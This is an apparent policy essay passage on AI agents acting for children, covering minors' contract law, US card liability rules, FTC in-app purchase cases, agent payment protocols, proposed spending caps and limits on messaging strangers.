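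In May 2026 another federal court reached a similar conclusion about Roku, a streaming company, as the National Law Review reported. The guardians had accepted updated terms knowing that their children used the service. These decisions suggest that a child who uses an AI agent on a parent's account could be bound by some of the terms the parent accepted, even though the child could have cancelled the same terms on their own account.

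A federal court in Virginia had gone further in 2008, when it refused to let four high school students cancel their agreement with the plagiarism checker Turnitin because they had already benefited from it by getting grades. Preston argues convincingly that the judge misapplied the law. Minors only have to return what they received under the contract and still have, and these students got their grades from their teachers. The appeals court decided the case on copyright grounds instead.

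Courts are stricter about who can consent for a parent. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2026), an educational software company's terms had schools declare that they could consent to data collection on parents' behalf. The company argued that the schools had therefore also accepted arbitration for the parents. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because, under California law, a person's claim to be an agent doesn't alone prove that they are one, and because the schools had claimed authority only over data collection.

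The decision isn't binding precedent, but both reasons also apply to AI agents. If a child's agent sends a marketplace a message that a parent has agreed, the marketplace would need better evidence than the message. A parent who approves a $180 payment also hasn't necessarily approved every term that comes with it.

But parents can accept terms later through their actions. The judges sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether the parents, after learning of the terms, had ratified them by letting their children keep using the software. They put the burden on the parents to show that this use was not voluntary. A seller might make a similar argument against a parent who discovers the console and lets the child keep it.

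### From contract law to refusal

An agent need not refuse to make a contract for a child just because the contract won't bind the child. The sale is lawful, and if the child disaffirms it, the seller bears the loss. A shopkeeper who sells a comic to a 10-year-old takes the same risk, and businesses have long accepted it on the internet too. In a 2010 survey that Preston cites, 48% of American teens who used the internet had bought something online.

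A better argument for refusing is that the rule may be meant to discourage adults from making contracts with minors, which it can do only when the adult knows or suspects that the buyer is a minor. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that third parties need to know about the principal to decide whether to do business. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is 10, but the console's seller may see only a polite, well-spelled message from an agent. The seller still bears the risk, but the agent makes it harder to notice.

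I think this argument has some merit, but not enough to justify a ban on all buying. Sellers can't tell when a child is using an ordinary checkout page either, and they can't lose much on a $12 sale. The argument gets stronger as the price rises, especially when the seller is a private person who may have spent the money by the time the child cancels.

Lasting commitments such as subscriptions deserve more caution because a child can weaken their right to cancel by continuing to use the service, as happened in the Facebook and Roblox cases. A child with a subscription may still be using the service at 18, when continued use can ratify the contract. An agent that renews the subscription automatically would make this more likely.

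A child who has borrowed money can disaffirm the loan by refusing to repay it, which is easier than getting a refund from a stranger. But the agent would be arranging a loan that the lender may be unable to collect, and the child might still owe a reasonable price if the money went on necessaries. Lawmakers have singled out credit before. Germany's pocket-money rule requires full payment, and O'Hare records that in 1970 the Australian states of Tasmania and Victoria treated loans to minors as void, as well as credit for anything except necessaries.

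For large, lasting or credit-based commitments, it is often simplest for a parent to be the buyer. The parent has full capacity, the seller gets an enforceable contract, and nobody has to decide whether a child can appoint an agent. For a small purchase that the child pays for in full, involving a parent this way would be a lot of trouble for little benefit. Preston suggests that minors may not even need the right to cancel when they pay a standard, published price in a competitive market where information is easy to find.

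On this reasoning, an agent could order a $12 paperback for a 14-year-old who has the money, but should involve a parent before committing the same child to a two-year phone contract. The used console is harder to judge. The price is moderate and the child pays it all at once, but a private seller has no standard price and may be unable to give a refund.

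## Which purchases should an agent refuse to make for a child?

Whether an agent should refuse a purchase depends partly on whose money the child is spending. A 14-year-old could pay for a $180 console with an allowance, a parent's card or borrowed money. If the purchase goes wrong, a different person may bear the loss in each case, and an agent can't tell from a saved card number whose money it is.

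### Whose money is it?

US law makes it hard for anyone under 21 to get their own credit card. Congress tightened the rules in the CARD Act of 2009, and Regulation Z sets out the details. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*, a card issuer needs a written application from anyone under 21. It also needs either evidence that the applicant can make the minimum payments independently or the signature of someone aged 21 or over who can afford the payments and agrees to be liable for the debt. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

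This rule sets no minimum age, so it doesn't by itself exclude a 16-year-old with a job. An issuer may count money that somebody else regularly transfers into the applicant's bank account, which could include an allowance. A better reason for issuers to turn minors down is that a minor can disaffirm the debt. The rule covers only credit card accounts, so it may not apply to an instalment plan offered by a shop at the checkout.

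Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes it an offence to send a minor a document inviting them to borrow money if the sender hopes to profit. An agent that collected loan offers for a 16-year-old in Manchester would be doing something close to what the law is meant to prevent.

A child can still carry a credit card as an authorized user, someone the account holder allows to use the account. The CFPB exempts authorized users from the under-21 rule if they aren't liable for the debt. The parent is the borrower, even though the card may have the child's name on it.

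A parent puts money on a teenager's debit or prepaid card, and the child can usually spend only what is there. Many of these cards come with an app that lets the parent set spending limits and block certain kinds of merchant. Card networks assign each merchant a category code, and the issuer declines payments to merchants whose codes the parent has blocked.

A code describes only the shop, though, so a supermarket has the same code whether the customer buys bread or beer. An AI agent can read the product page, so it can refuse the beer and buy the bread. But a block on the card still works if the agent makes a mistake or the child shops without the agent, so a family would be safest with both.

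### Who pays when a child uses a parent's card?

Under US law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for "unauthorized use" of a credit card. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines this as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. If that person orders something online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. So a parent whose child secretly copies a card number and gives it to an agent shouldn't have to pay for a console the agent buys with it.

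But a cardholder who gives a child or other family member a card and lets them buy things is liable even if that person goes beyond the permission. The cardholder remains liable for new purchases until they tell the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. If a mother lends her son a credit card to buy $20 worth of groceries and he also buys a $180 console, she owes the full $200.

Apparent authority depends on how the parent's own conduct looks to others, and it is harder to predict because Regulation Z leaves the details to state law. According to *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, the $50 limit doesn't protect a cardholder from charges made with apparent authority. The main issue in a 2004 credit card appeal was what creates this authority (Rogers, 2004). A parent who has paid for a child's purchases through an agent for months without objecting may have trouble arguing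 that the next one was unauthorized.

Regulation E covers debit and prepaid cards. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is not "unauthorized" if the account holder gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the account holder has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. A parent who hands over a debit card is therefore in the same position as one who hands over a credit card, except that the money leaves the parent's bank account immediately.

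If the child took the debit card without permission, the parent's share depends on how quickly the parent tells the bank. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out three levels:

- A parent who tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing owes at most $50.
- After that, the limit is generally $500.
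- There is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first unauthorized one, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

The bank can't charge the parent more for carelessness, and Benton notes that the card networks generally promise zero liability for unauthorized debit transactions. Under EU and UK payment services rules, however, a customer who was grossly negligent has to bear the full unauthorized payment, rather than the normal maximum of €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK.

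| How the child pays for the console | Who bears the $180 under US card rules? |
|---|---|
| Copies the number of a parent's credit card without permission | Not the parent |
| Uses a credit card that a parent lent for groceries | The parent |
| Uses a debit card that a parent lent for groceries | The parent |
| Takes a parent's debit card without permission | The parent, usually up to $50 if the parent reports it promptly |
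| Uses the child's own prepaid card | The child |

These rules determine who owes the bank. A child may still be able to disaffirm the purchase and ask the seller for a refund. When the bank can't charge the parent, it often takes the money back from the seller, so the seller may lose both the console and the $180.

It isn't clear how the rules apply when a parent saves a card in an AI agent's account and lets a child use the same computer. The bank could argue that the parent furnished the card to the child, because Regulation E covers any "means of access" to an account, not only the card itself. The parent could answer that only the AI company received the card. Neither regulation mentions this situation. Until a court or regulator decides, an agent shouldn't treat a saved card as proof that the parent has agreed to a child's purchase, because the parent may have to pay even if they didn't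 agree.

### What went wrong with in-app purchases

Parents had a similar problem in the early 2010s, when children playing games on a device could buy things with a tap or two, using their parents' card details saved in an app store account. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a series of cases about these purchases. The cases are the best available evidence of how consent to children's purchases fails in practice.

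In January 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with Apple. According to the FTC's complaint, when parents entered a password to approve one purchase, Apple didn't tell them that their child could then make unlimited purchases for 15 minutes. Single charges generally ranged from 99 cents to $99.99. One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the app *Tap Pet Hotel*.

Google at first required no password for purchases. The FTC (2014) alleged that when Google added a password prompt in 2012, the prompt didn't show the price, and entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes without entering it again. Google's employees knew about the problem and called it "friendly fraud" and "family fraud".

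Amazon, which fought its case in court, also didn't require a password for in-app purchases by default at first. In March 2012 it added a password prompt for single purchases of $20 or more, but the prompt didn't appear when smaller purchases added up to more than $20, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016). A child could therefore have made any number of $19 purchases without a parent's password. In 2013 Amazon began asking for a password when a second purchase came within five minutes of the first, but entering it once often allowed further purchases for the next hour. Even after that, owners of first-generation Kindle devices, which no longer received updates, could make purchases of $1 or less without a password, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

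In April 2016 the court found that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents without their express informed consent. Amazon had argued that its generous refunds meant customers weren't harmed. The judge disagreed because many customers probably never noticed the charges, and those who did had to spend time getting their money back. Amazon also claimed that customers prefer a seamless experience. The judge answered that asking clearly for consent at the start could be more seamless than Amazon's unpredictable prompts.

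Fortune (2016) reported that the judge rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and told Amazon to set up a year-long claims process. The FTC (2017) later said that more than $70 million in charges might qualify for refunds.

The two later cases were about games. In December 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The FTC alleged that until 2018 children could buy V-Bucks, the game's currency, by pressing buttons, without any action by the cardholder. Players of all ages could also buy things by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. When customers disputed charges with their card companies, Epic locked their accounts. The FTC later finalized the order, which bans Epic from locking customers out of their accounts for disputing charges.

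In January 2025 the maker of *Genshin Impact* settled a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint about loot boxes, which are paid bundles with random contents. Players bought virtual currency with real money and then had to exchange it several times before they could open a box. The FTC alleged that this confused children about how much they were spending, and that some had spent hundreds or thousands of dollars on rare prizes.

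| Company | Main fault in the design | Sum | Consent required afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | One password opened a 15-minute window for unlimited purchases | At least $32.5 million in refunds | Express and informed, and open to withdrawal if it covers future charges |
| Google | No password at first, then a prompt without a price and a 30-minute window | At least $19 million in refunds | The same as for Apple |
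| Amazon | No password at first, then one only for single purchases of $20 or more | More than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds | None, because the court refused an injunction |
| Epic Games | No cardholder consent for V-Bucks until 2018, and easy accidental purchases | $245 million for refunds | The customer's affirmative consent to charges |
| Maker of *Genshin Impact* | Misleading odds and several layers of currency | $20 million penalty | A parent's affirmative express consent before a child under 16 buys a loot box |

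All of these except Amazon's were settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The loot box restriction was also disputed within the FTC. Two of its five commissioners at the time, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the claims about privacy and misleading odds but dissented from the rest of the complaint, including the claim that selling loot boxes and virtual currency to minors in this way was unfair.

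European regulators are working on the same kind of problem. In September 2026, EU consumer protection authorities took action against nine game companies, including Ubisoft, Supercell and the *Minecraft* developer Mojang, over their in-game currencies (Wagner, 2026, *European Consumer Protection Agencies Take Action Game Companies With Ingame Purchases*).

An AI agent with a saved card could repeat most of these faults. A parent who approves "get what I need for the game" sets no price, time limit or maximum number of purchases, so the approval is broader than Apple's 15-minute window. Boredom or fatigue also won't stop an agent from buying more. A parent's approval should therefore cover a specific purchase at a stated total price, and expire once the agent has paid.

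### What payment protocols for agents record

Several companies have published protocols (shared technical rules) for payments by AI agents. These could help with children's purchases if they included a way to send the seller the buyer's age or proof that a parent had agreed.

Today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead uses records called mandates, which are meant to verify that a user authorized a particular purchase and that the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and to establish who is accountable if something goes wrong. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate secures what the user is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

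These records would help a parent who wants to know what an agent bought. But a mandate records only what the user agreed to. It could accurately show that a 14-year-old authorized an agent to buy a console, without establishing that the child was old enough to agree or had a right to use the card.

AP2 has also let users approve purchases in advance. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a software package based on an earlier version of AP2, includes an Intent Mandate with a setting that lets the agent buy without asking again once the user's conditions are met. A parent could conveniently use this to approve a class of purchases, such as school books up to $15 each, but if a child sets the conditions, it is another way to buy without a parent's approval.

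The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, divides the work differently, with one part for checkout and another for payment. The buyer's details at checkout are a first name, a last name, an email address and an optional phone number. Stripe's example for developers includes all four for a buyer named John Doe, but no age. The payment part turns the user's card into a token, which the protocol limits by amount, currency, expiry date and merchant.

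The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can work with AP2, has nearly the same list of buyer details as AP2. The January version of UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) lists a first name, last name, email address and phone number, all optional. Neither protocol's list has a field for age or a guardian's approval, and AP2's description of its mandates doesn't mention a guardian's approval either.

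Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it apart from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token registered to a particular agent. Both can help a shop identify the paying agent, but the shop can't tell from that whether a parent or a child typed the request.

An AI company could still use these protocols for guardian approval without waiting for a new field. Suppose the parent, not the child, authorizes the payment token for the console. The token could be limited to $180, work only at that marketplace, and expire the same evening. If the child then found a $25 game, the agent would need another approval. The seller would see an ordinary authorized payment, which protects the child's privacy but gives the seller no warning that the buyer may be a minor.

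A separate field for guardian approval would give the seller that warning, but only at shops that chose to support it. In UCP, AP2's mandates are an optional extension, active only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. A guardian extension would probably work the same way, at least at first. It makes more sense for the AI company to enforce the limits itself before its agent contacts a shop.

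### Purchases to refuse

An agent should refuse to make four kinds of purchase for a child, even if a parent approves. A parent who is legally allowed to make one of these purchases can do so without the child's agent.

An agent should first refuse to buy anything on credit for a child, because the child could owe money that nobody has set aside. This limit should cover credit cards, loans and pay-later plans, including those without interest. US law already requires an adult's signature or proof of independent means before a young person gets a credit card, and an agent could get around the purpose of that rule by accepting an instalment plan at a checkout. The agent can still explain how credit works or calculate how long the child would need to save for a $180 purchase.

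Age-restricted goods are the easiest case. If the law forbids selling alcohol to a 14-year-old, a parent's approval generally doesn't make the sale legal. The agent should apply the legal age limit where the child lives, or the shop's limit if it is higher. In some places, age ratings for games and films are only advice. There, a parent can reasonably let a 14-year-old play a game rated for older teenagers, so the agent should ask the parent instead of refusing.

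An agent should also refuse to place bets for a child or add money to a gambling account. Gambling laws usually set a minimum age, and losses can grow quickly when software places the bets.

Paid random rewards, such as loot boxes, are the most debatable of the four. The *Genshin Impact* order lets children under 16 buy them with a parent's consent, and Ferguson objected even to that restriction in his dissent. Why, then, should an agent refuse these purchases instead of asking the parent?

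An agent should refuse to buy loot boxes for a child because a parent who approves "$2 for a loot box" knows the price of one attempt but probably not the likely total for the prize. If a $2 box has a 1% chance of containing the character the child wants, it takes 100 boxes, or $200, on average to get it. Even after 100 boxes, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the child still won't have it. An agent could also open boxes all night if the child told it to continue until the character appeared.

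Refusing to buy loot boxes for a child seems like the better default, because the child loses very little. A parent who is happy to buy them can do so in the game. A spending cap would also reduce the damage, and a provider could defend asking for a guardian's approval instead if the request showed the odds and the average cost.

### Purchases that need a parent

A subscription can look cheaper than it is. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (July 2026) described an FTC complaint about a network of apps in which a $1.99 charge turned into $45 a month, or more than $500 a year. One way users reached the charge was through a personality quiz that ended at a credit card form.

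An agent should treat any purchase that renews automatically, including a free trial, as a subscription, because the first payment alone can make it look like a small one-time purchase, such as a $1.99 notebook. The agent should show the parent the full price, how often the seller will charge it and how to cancel. If a child asks the agent to cancel a subscription that the child is paying for, the agent shouldn't need a parent's approval, since cancelling reduces what the child owes.

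An agent must also get a guardian's approval before using a parent's saved card, whatever the price. The parent may have to pay even for purchases that go beyond what they allowed, and the *Amazon* case shows that small charges can go unnoticed. A parent who finds this tiresome can approve a class of purchases in advance, such as up to $30 a month at one bookshop. A child should also need approval to save a new card with an agent or a shop, because a saved card makes every later purchase easier.

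Finally, a parent should approve any purchase above a set amount. Parents should be able to change the amount, including to zero, but the provider needs to choose a default for the many families who will never open the settings. Neither the card rules nor the FTC's cases give a correct figure. A default that is too high offers little protection, and one that is too low will send parents so many requests that they may approve them without reading.

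### Purchases an agent can simply make

A child's agent can make a small one-off purchase, such as a $12 paperback, without asking a parent if the money comes from an allowance or another balance that a parent has funded for the child to spend. The parent has already decided how much the child may spend, and the child can't lose more than the balance. Germany's pocket-money rule is based on a similar idea.

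The agent should check the total price, including tax and delivery, before it buys. It should also ask the child to confirm the order, in case it has picked the wrong book.

| Purchase | What the agent should do | Help it can still give |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on credit, including pay-later plans | Refuse | Explain the cost, or plan how to save up |
| Goods the child is legally too young to buy | Refuse | Suggest something the child may buy |
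| Bets and deposits with gambling companies | Refuse | Explain the odds |
| Loot boxes and other paid random rewards | Refuse | Work out what a prize costs on average |
| Subscriptions and trials that renew | Seek guardian approval | Compare plans and yearly prices |
| Any use of a parent's saved card, or saving a new card | Seek guardian approval | Prepare the order |
| One-off purchases above a cap | Seek guardian approval | Compare prices and sellers |
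| One-off purchases within the caps, from a balance the parent funded | Do it once the child confirms | Keep a record of the spending |

### Why one cap isn't enough

If a provider limits each purchase to $20, a child can still spend $179.82 on a game by telling the agent to buy 18 packs of coins at $9.99 each. Amazon's $20 threshold had the same weakness, except that children had to make each purchase themselves.

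A cumulative cap closes the gap. Let *p* be the total price of the next purchase, and *S* the amount that the agent has spent for the child in the past 30 days without a parent's approval. Let *L* be the limit for one purchase and *C* the limit for 30 days. The agent may buy without asking a parent only if both of these are true:

- *p* ≤ *L*
- *S* + *p* ≤ *C*

If *L* is $20 and *C* is $50, the child can buy five packs of coins for $49.95. The sixth would bring the total to $59.94, so the agent has to ask the parent. A family might choose very different amounts.

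European banks already use a combination like this for a related purpose. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, an EU regulation on payment security, a bank can skip its usual extra identity check for an online payment of up to €30. It has to check again once such payments pass €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses.

The cap works only if the provider counts correctly, and there are several ways to get this wrong:

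- **Separate counts.** If each conversation or shop has its own count, the child can start again by opening a new chat. The provider should keep one total for the child, covering every agent that acts on the child's behalf.
- **Simultaneous purchases.** Two agents might each see that $15 is left and spend it at the same moment. The system has to set the money aside before either agent pays.
- **Calendar months.** If the count resets on the first of the month, the child can spend $50 on October 31 and another $50 the next day. A rolling period of 30 days prevents this.
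- **Split payments.** A console that costs $180 is a $180 purchase even if the seller accepts nine payments of $20.
- **Game currency.** The agent should count coins at the price in real money when the child buys them. It also shouldn't spend the coins on loot boxes later, since that would get around the limit on random rewards.

The payment token in the Agentic Commerce Protocol can't track a child's total spending alone, because each token is limited to a particular merchant and the child may be buying from several. The AI company could keep the total, or the bank could keep it on the child's card. A limit on the card also covers what the child buys without an agent. The AI company's total is still useful because it can leave out purchases that a parent has approved, and the bank may not know about those approvals.

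### The $180 payment

The console's price is above the example limits for both a single purchase and 30 days, so the agent would have to ask a parent before paying for it, even if the child had $200 on a prepaid card.

The agent needs the mother's approval to use her saved card for the child, whatever the console costs. If the marketplace offers four payments of $45, the agent should refuse the installment plan but can ask the mother about paying the full price. If the child suggests sending the seller $20 at a time, the agent should treat the payments as one purchase of $180.

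The agent should tell the parent which console it wants to buy, the seller, the total price, and the card or balance it will use. It should also warn that a private seller may not give refunds. If the parent approves, the agent can make that one payment. If the parent says no or doesn't answer in time, the agent should not buy the console.

The safest way to buy the console from a stranger may be on the mother's own credit card, which the agent should never use without asking her. US credit card rules let a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. Regulation E protects the child's prepaid card against unauthorized transfers, but it probably wouldn't help if the seller took the money and sent nothing, because the child authorized the payment.

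A parent's approval of a payment shouldn't also count as approval for the agent to message the seller or send a home address. A parent looking at a price may not think about either.

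## Should an agent message strangers for a child?

An agent should write to a private stranger for a child only if a parent approves both the recipient and the message. It can usually write to a shop's help desk, a school or a library without asking a parent. This rule only works if software can tell who is a stranger.

### Who counts as a stranger?

People decide who is a stranger by familiarity and trust, which software can't check. But it can check lists. For an agent acting for a child, a stranger is any recipient who is on none of these three:

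- the child's contacts
- a list of people a guardian has approved
- a list of organisations the provider has verified

The child's contacts are the weakest of the three, because a child can save anyone's number in seconds, including that of someone they met in a game last night. The agent should at least ignore contacts that it saved itself or that the child added during the same task. Someone who has been in the contacts for months may still be dangerous, but the child already talks to them, so the agent adds less risk by messaging them than by starting a new conversation.

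A guardian's list of approved contacts is better evidence, but most families probably won't make one. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) cites a 2024 figure that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools. So the rule also has to work for families without a list. Parents may find it easier to approve people one at a time, as needed. In 2025, Apple announced a similar feature that lets a child ask a parent for permission to contact a new phone number.

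A few details decide whether the definition works:

- **Addresses, not names.** The agent should match the exact phone number or email address, since anyone can call themselves "Mum".
- **Groups.** If one member of a group chat is a stranger, the whole group counts as strangers.
- **Public posts.** A post that anyone can answer, such as "Wanted: used console", is a message to strangers.
- **Replies.** A stranger who writes first is still a stranger.
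- **Marketplaces.** The marketplace's own help desk belongs to a verified organisation, but its private sellers do not, even if the agent reaches both through the same website.

### What the figures on unwanted contact measure

eSafety's *Digital use and risk* reports that 14% of Australian children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming-type behaviour online, which eSafety defined as coming from adults or from children at least four years older. The figure comes from a nationally representative survey of 2,629 children between December 2024 and February 2025.

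Adelaide University's *Grooming related messages reach almost two thirds of children* reports a much higher figure from a smaller study. Nearly two-thirds of about 300 Australians aged 10 to 17 had received at least one grooming-related message from an online stranger in the past year. The researchers counted messages from strangers of any age, including ordinary-sounding questions such as "What school do you go to?" About one in five children had been asked by someone they knew only online to send photos or videos of themselves or to meet in person.

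Other researchers asked young people about their past experiences. eSafety's *1 in 4 girls sexually propositioned online before adulthood* reports that 17.7% of participants had experienced online sexual solicitation by an adult. Bannister's *'Startling' study shows risk of online harm to children* gives the sample as 3,500 people aged 16 to 24.

Police and hotline figures include only what people report. UK police recorded 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year, according to figures the children's charity NSPCC published in November 2025. Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) repeats these figures.

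The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, up 158% from 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes part of the rise to a 2024 law that required companies to report enticement. The reports are not confirmed crimes, and several may concern the same child. In more than 800 of them, an offender had travelled to meet a child.

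These figures mostly describe people who approached children, so none of them measures how dangerous it is for a child's agent to write to a seller. A man selling a console has not gone looking for a child, and the risk from one message to him is probably far lower than 14%.

The Adelaide study suggests that the early stages of grooming are hard to recognise. Many of the children felt indifferent about the messages and often believed they were talking to another child. A seller also has innocent reasons to ask where a buyer lives and when somebody will be home, so an agent that waits for an obviously sinister message may already have answered several harmful questions.

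### Platforms mostly guard against the adult's first message

Instagram puts teenagers into Teen Accounts, where by default only existing connections can message them. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen this setting, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*.

Testers have found gaps in Instagram's safety tools. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) examined the tools, and the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reported that adults could easily message teenagers who didn't follow them. Meta fixed that after the tests, but minors could still start conversations with adults on Reels, Instagram's short-video feature.

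That remaining gap matters more for agents than the one Meta closed. When an agent writes to a stranger for a child, the first message comes from the child's side, so a rule against adults making contact doesn't stop it. Under Instagram's message settings, people a user has "chatted with before" can always message that user unless blocked. One question from an agent could therefore let an adult keep messaging a teenager until the teenager blocks them.

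Roblox limits both whom children can message and who can message them. Since January 2026, users everywhere have had to pass a facial age check before they can chat, and Roblox sorts them into age bands. It designed the system to keep children under 16 from communicating with adults (Roblox, 2026). A 14-year-old can chat with users aged 9 to 17, while 16- and 17-year-olds can chat with people up to 24, as Roblox told Ofcom, the UK regulator. These limits don't apply to "trusted friends" of any age. The age estimates for under-18s are off by 1.4 years on average, so Roblox will put some users in the wrong band.

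OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists a rule that barred adults from starting direct messages with teens in Sora, the company's video app. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, so the rule no longer applies there.

According to Reuters' *Snapchat starts disabling friend-finder feature for UK children, regulator says* (2026), Snapchat began switching off its "Find Friends" feature by default for UK children in November. Ofcom had expected age checks by the end of the summer, but Snapchat now promises them by the end of the year. Ofcom (2026) says the new protections apply only in the UK.

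| Platform | Main restriction | Is it still in force? | Does it stop a child from writing to an adult stranger first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Unconnected people can't message teens | Yes | Not on Reels, when testers checked in 2025 |
| Roblox | Users chat only with nearby age bands | Yes | Yes for under-16s, apart from trusted friends |
| Snapchat | No friend suggestions for children by default | UK only, and still rolling out | No, it only makes strangers harder to find |
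| Sora | Adults can't start direct messages with teens | No, the app has closed | No |

The UK government wants broader limits. It plans to restrict contact from strangers for under-16s on services such as games, and to switch it off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to the culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026). The changes should take effect in spring 2027.

An agent can also message people through email, web forms and marketplaces, which may have no age rules. The California State Assembly's paper describes how risky contact can start in a game, continue on Discord and escalate on Instagram, while each company's parental controls cover only its own service. An AI company is in a better position because it can apply one rule to every message its agent sends.

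### What an agent adds

A 14-year-old can already write to a seller without help. An agent changes four things about that contact.

An agent can write to many people at once, which raises the chance that a child reaches someone dangerous. The share of sellers who would misuse contact with a child is unknown, but suppose it is one in 1,000. A child who writes to one seller then has a 0.1% chance of reaching such a person. If an agent asks 50 sellers for their best price, which the child would probably never have done by hand, the chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%.

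An agent also writes like an adult, so a decent seller is less likely to notice that the buyer is a child and ask for a parent. This may protect the child from someone who is looking for children, who is also less likely to notice, but only until they meet.

Another risk is that no person reads the conversation. A child who sees "Do your parents check your phone?" may feel uneasy and stop. An agent handling the replies in the background might answer, since answering questions is a normal part of buying something. A well-trained agent could recognise the warning signs better than the child, but it shouldn't be the only one reading the messages.

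Finally, an agent can agree to a meeting in person on the child's behalf. "Collection only, Saturday at 3" is an ordinary condition of sale, and an agent trying to complete the purchase may accept it. A child might accept it too, but would at least have to think about going.

Asking the child to confirm each message helps with the background conversation but does little about the other changes, since the child wants the console.

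### Should the agent say that it writes for a child?

The seller has good reasons to want to know the buyer's age. A 14-year-old can cancel the sale, and most adults wouldn't want to meet a child whose parents know nothing about it. If the agent leaves out the buyer's age, the message will mislead the seller even if every sentence in it is true.

An agent that discloses its user's age tells strangers that the user is a child, which a dangerous person would want to know. Platforms are trying to make children harder for strangers to find. Snap has promised to stop suggesting child users to adults they don't know, and Meta is developing a setting that hides teenagers' lists of connections. An agent that told 50 sellers its user's age would undo some of that work.

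It is best for the parent to become the buyer, as with large purchases. The agent can then truthfully tell the seller that it is acting for an adult, but only if the parent has actually taken over the purchase. If the child runs the conversation under the parent's name, the agent is deceiving the seller.

Organisations are different, since they often need to know they are dealing with a child. A library may have separate cards for under-16s, and a school has to know which pupil is writing. A help desk looking for a late parcel doesn't need to know the user's age. The agent should mention that its user is a minor when this would change the organisation's answer, and saying "under 18" will often be enough.

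If a recipient asks whether the user is an adult, the agent must not say yes or avoid the question. It can tell an organisation the truth, but if the recipient is a private individual, it should stop and pass the question to the parent. The agent can always say that an AI wrote the message, because that reveals nothing about the child.

### A limit for each kind of recipient

| Recipient or request | What the agent should do | Further limits |
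|---|---|---|
| Someone in the child's contacts or on the guardian's list | Send the message once the child confirms | The child reads the replies |
| A shop's help desk | Send it once the child confirms | Use the shop's official channel, and write only about a product or an order |
| A school | Send it once the child confirms | Write in the child's name, never a parent's |
| A library | Send it once the child confirms | Use the library's official channel |
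| A helpline | Hand off to the child | Don't ask for guardian approval |
| One private stranger | Seek guardian approval | Write for the parent, who sees every reply |
| Many private strangers at once | Refuse | Offer to compare public listings instead |
| A meeting between the child and a private stranger | Refuse | Pass the proposal to the parent |

A school is a safe recipient, but a message to it can still be dishonest. A 14-year-old might ask the agent to email the school, "My son is ill today." The agent should refuse, even if the message would come from a parent's account. It can help the same child ask a teacher for more time on an essay.

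If a child wants to contact a helpline, the agent should find the right number or open the chat, then let the child talk to the counsellor. The counsellor needs to hear from the child directly because an agent could leave out or soften the most important details. Requiring a parent's approval could stop the child from getting confidential help.

The agent also shouldn't write a private message for the child to send to a stranger, because the stranger would receive the same text as if the agent had sent it. It can explain what to ask about a used console, or prepare a message for the parent to send.

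An approval should cover one recipient and one purpose, such as asking about a particular listing. The agent should stop and alert the parent if the stranger wants to move to another app, asks for a photo of the buyer, or asks who else is at home. Approving a recipient does not settle what the agent may reveal in a message.

These limits can block or delay reasonable requests. A 16-year-old who wants to ask a small café about a Saturday job may find that the café isn't on any list of verified organisations, and a parent may take days to respond. Instagram, Roblox and the British plan all give teenagers more freedom at 16. A provider could reasonably do the same by letting 16- and 17-year-olds send a single message to a business's published address, provided they read the message first. I would not extend this to private individuals, whose addresses give less evidence of who will answer.

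### Writing to the console seller

The agent can't write to the seller for the 14-year-old because he isn't in the child's contacts, on a guardian's list or part of a verified organisation. The agent can compare listings, look up common faults in that model, and list the questions a buyer should ask.

If the child wants to go ahead, the agent asks the mother. It shows her the listing, what it can find out about the seller, and the exact message it would send. If she agrees, she becomes the buyer and the agent writes on her behalf, ideally from her own marketplace account so that the seller can't message the child. If she says no or doesn't answer, the agent sends nothing.

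Suppose the seller replies that he'll take $160 if they talk on WhatsApp, and asks whether anyone is at home after school. The agent shouldn't answer, even though the offer may be genuine and he may only want to know when to deliver. It should pass the message to the mother, who can decide whether to answer or find another seller.

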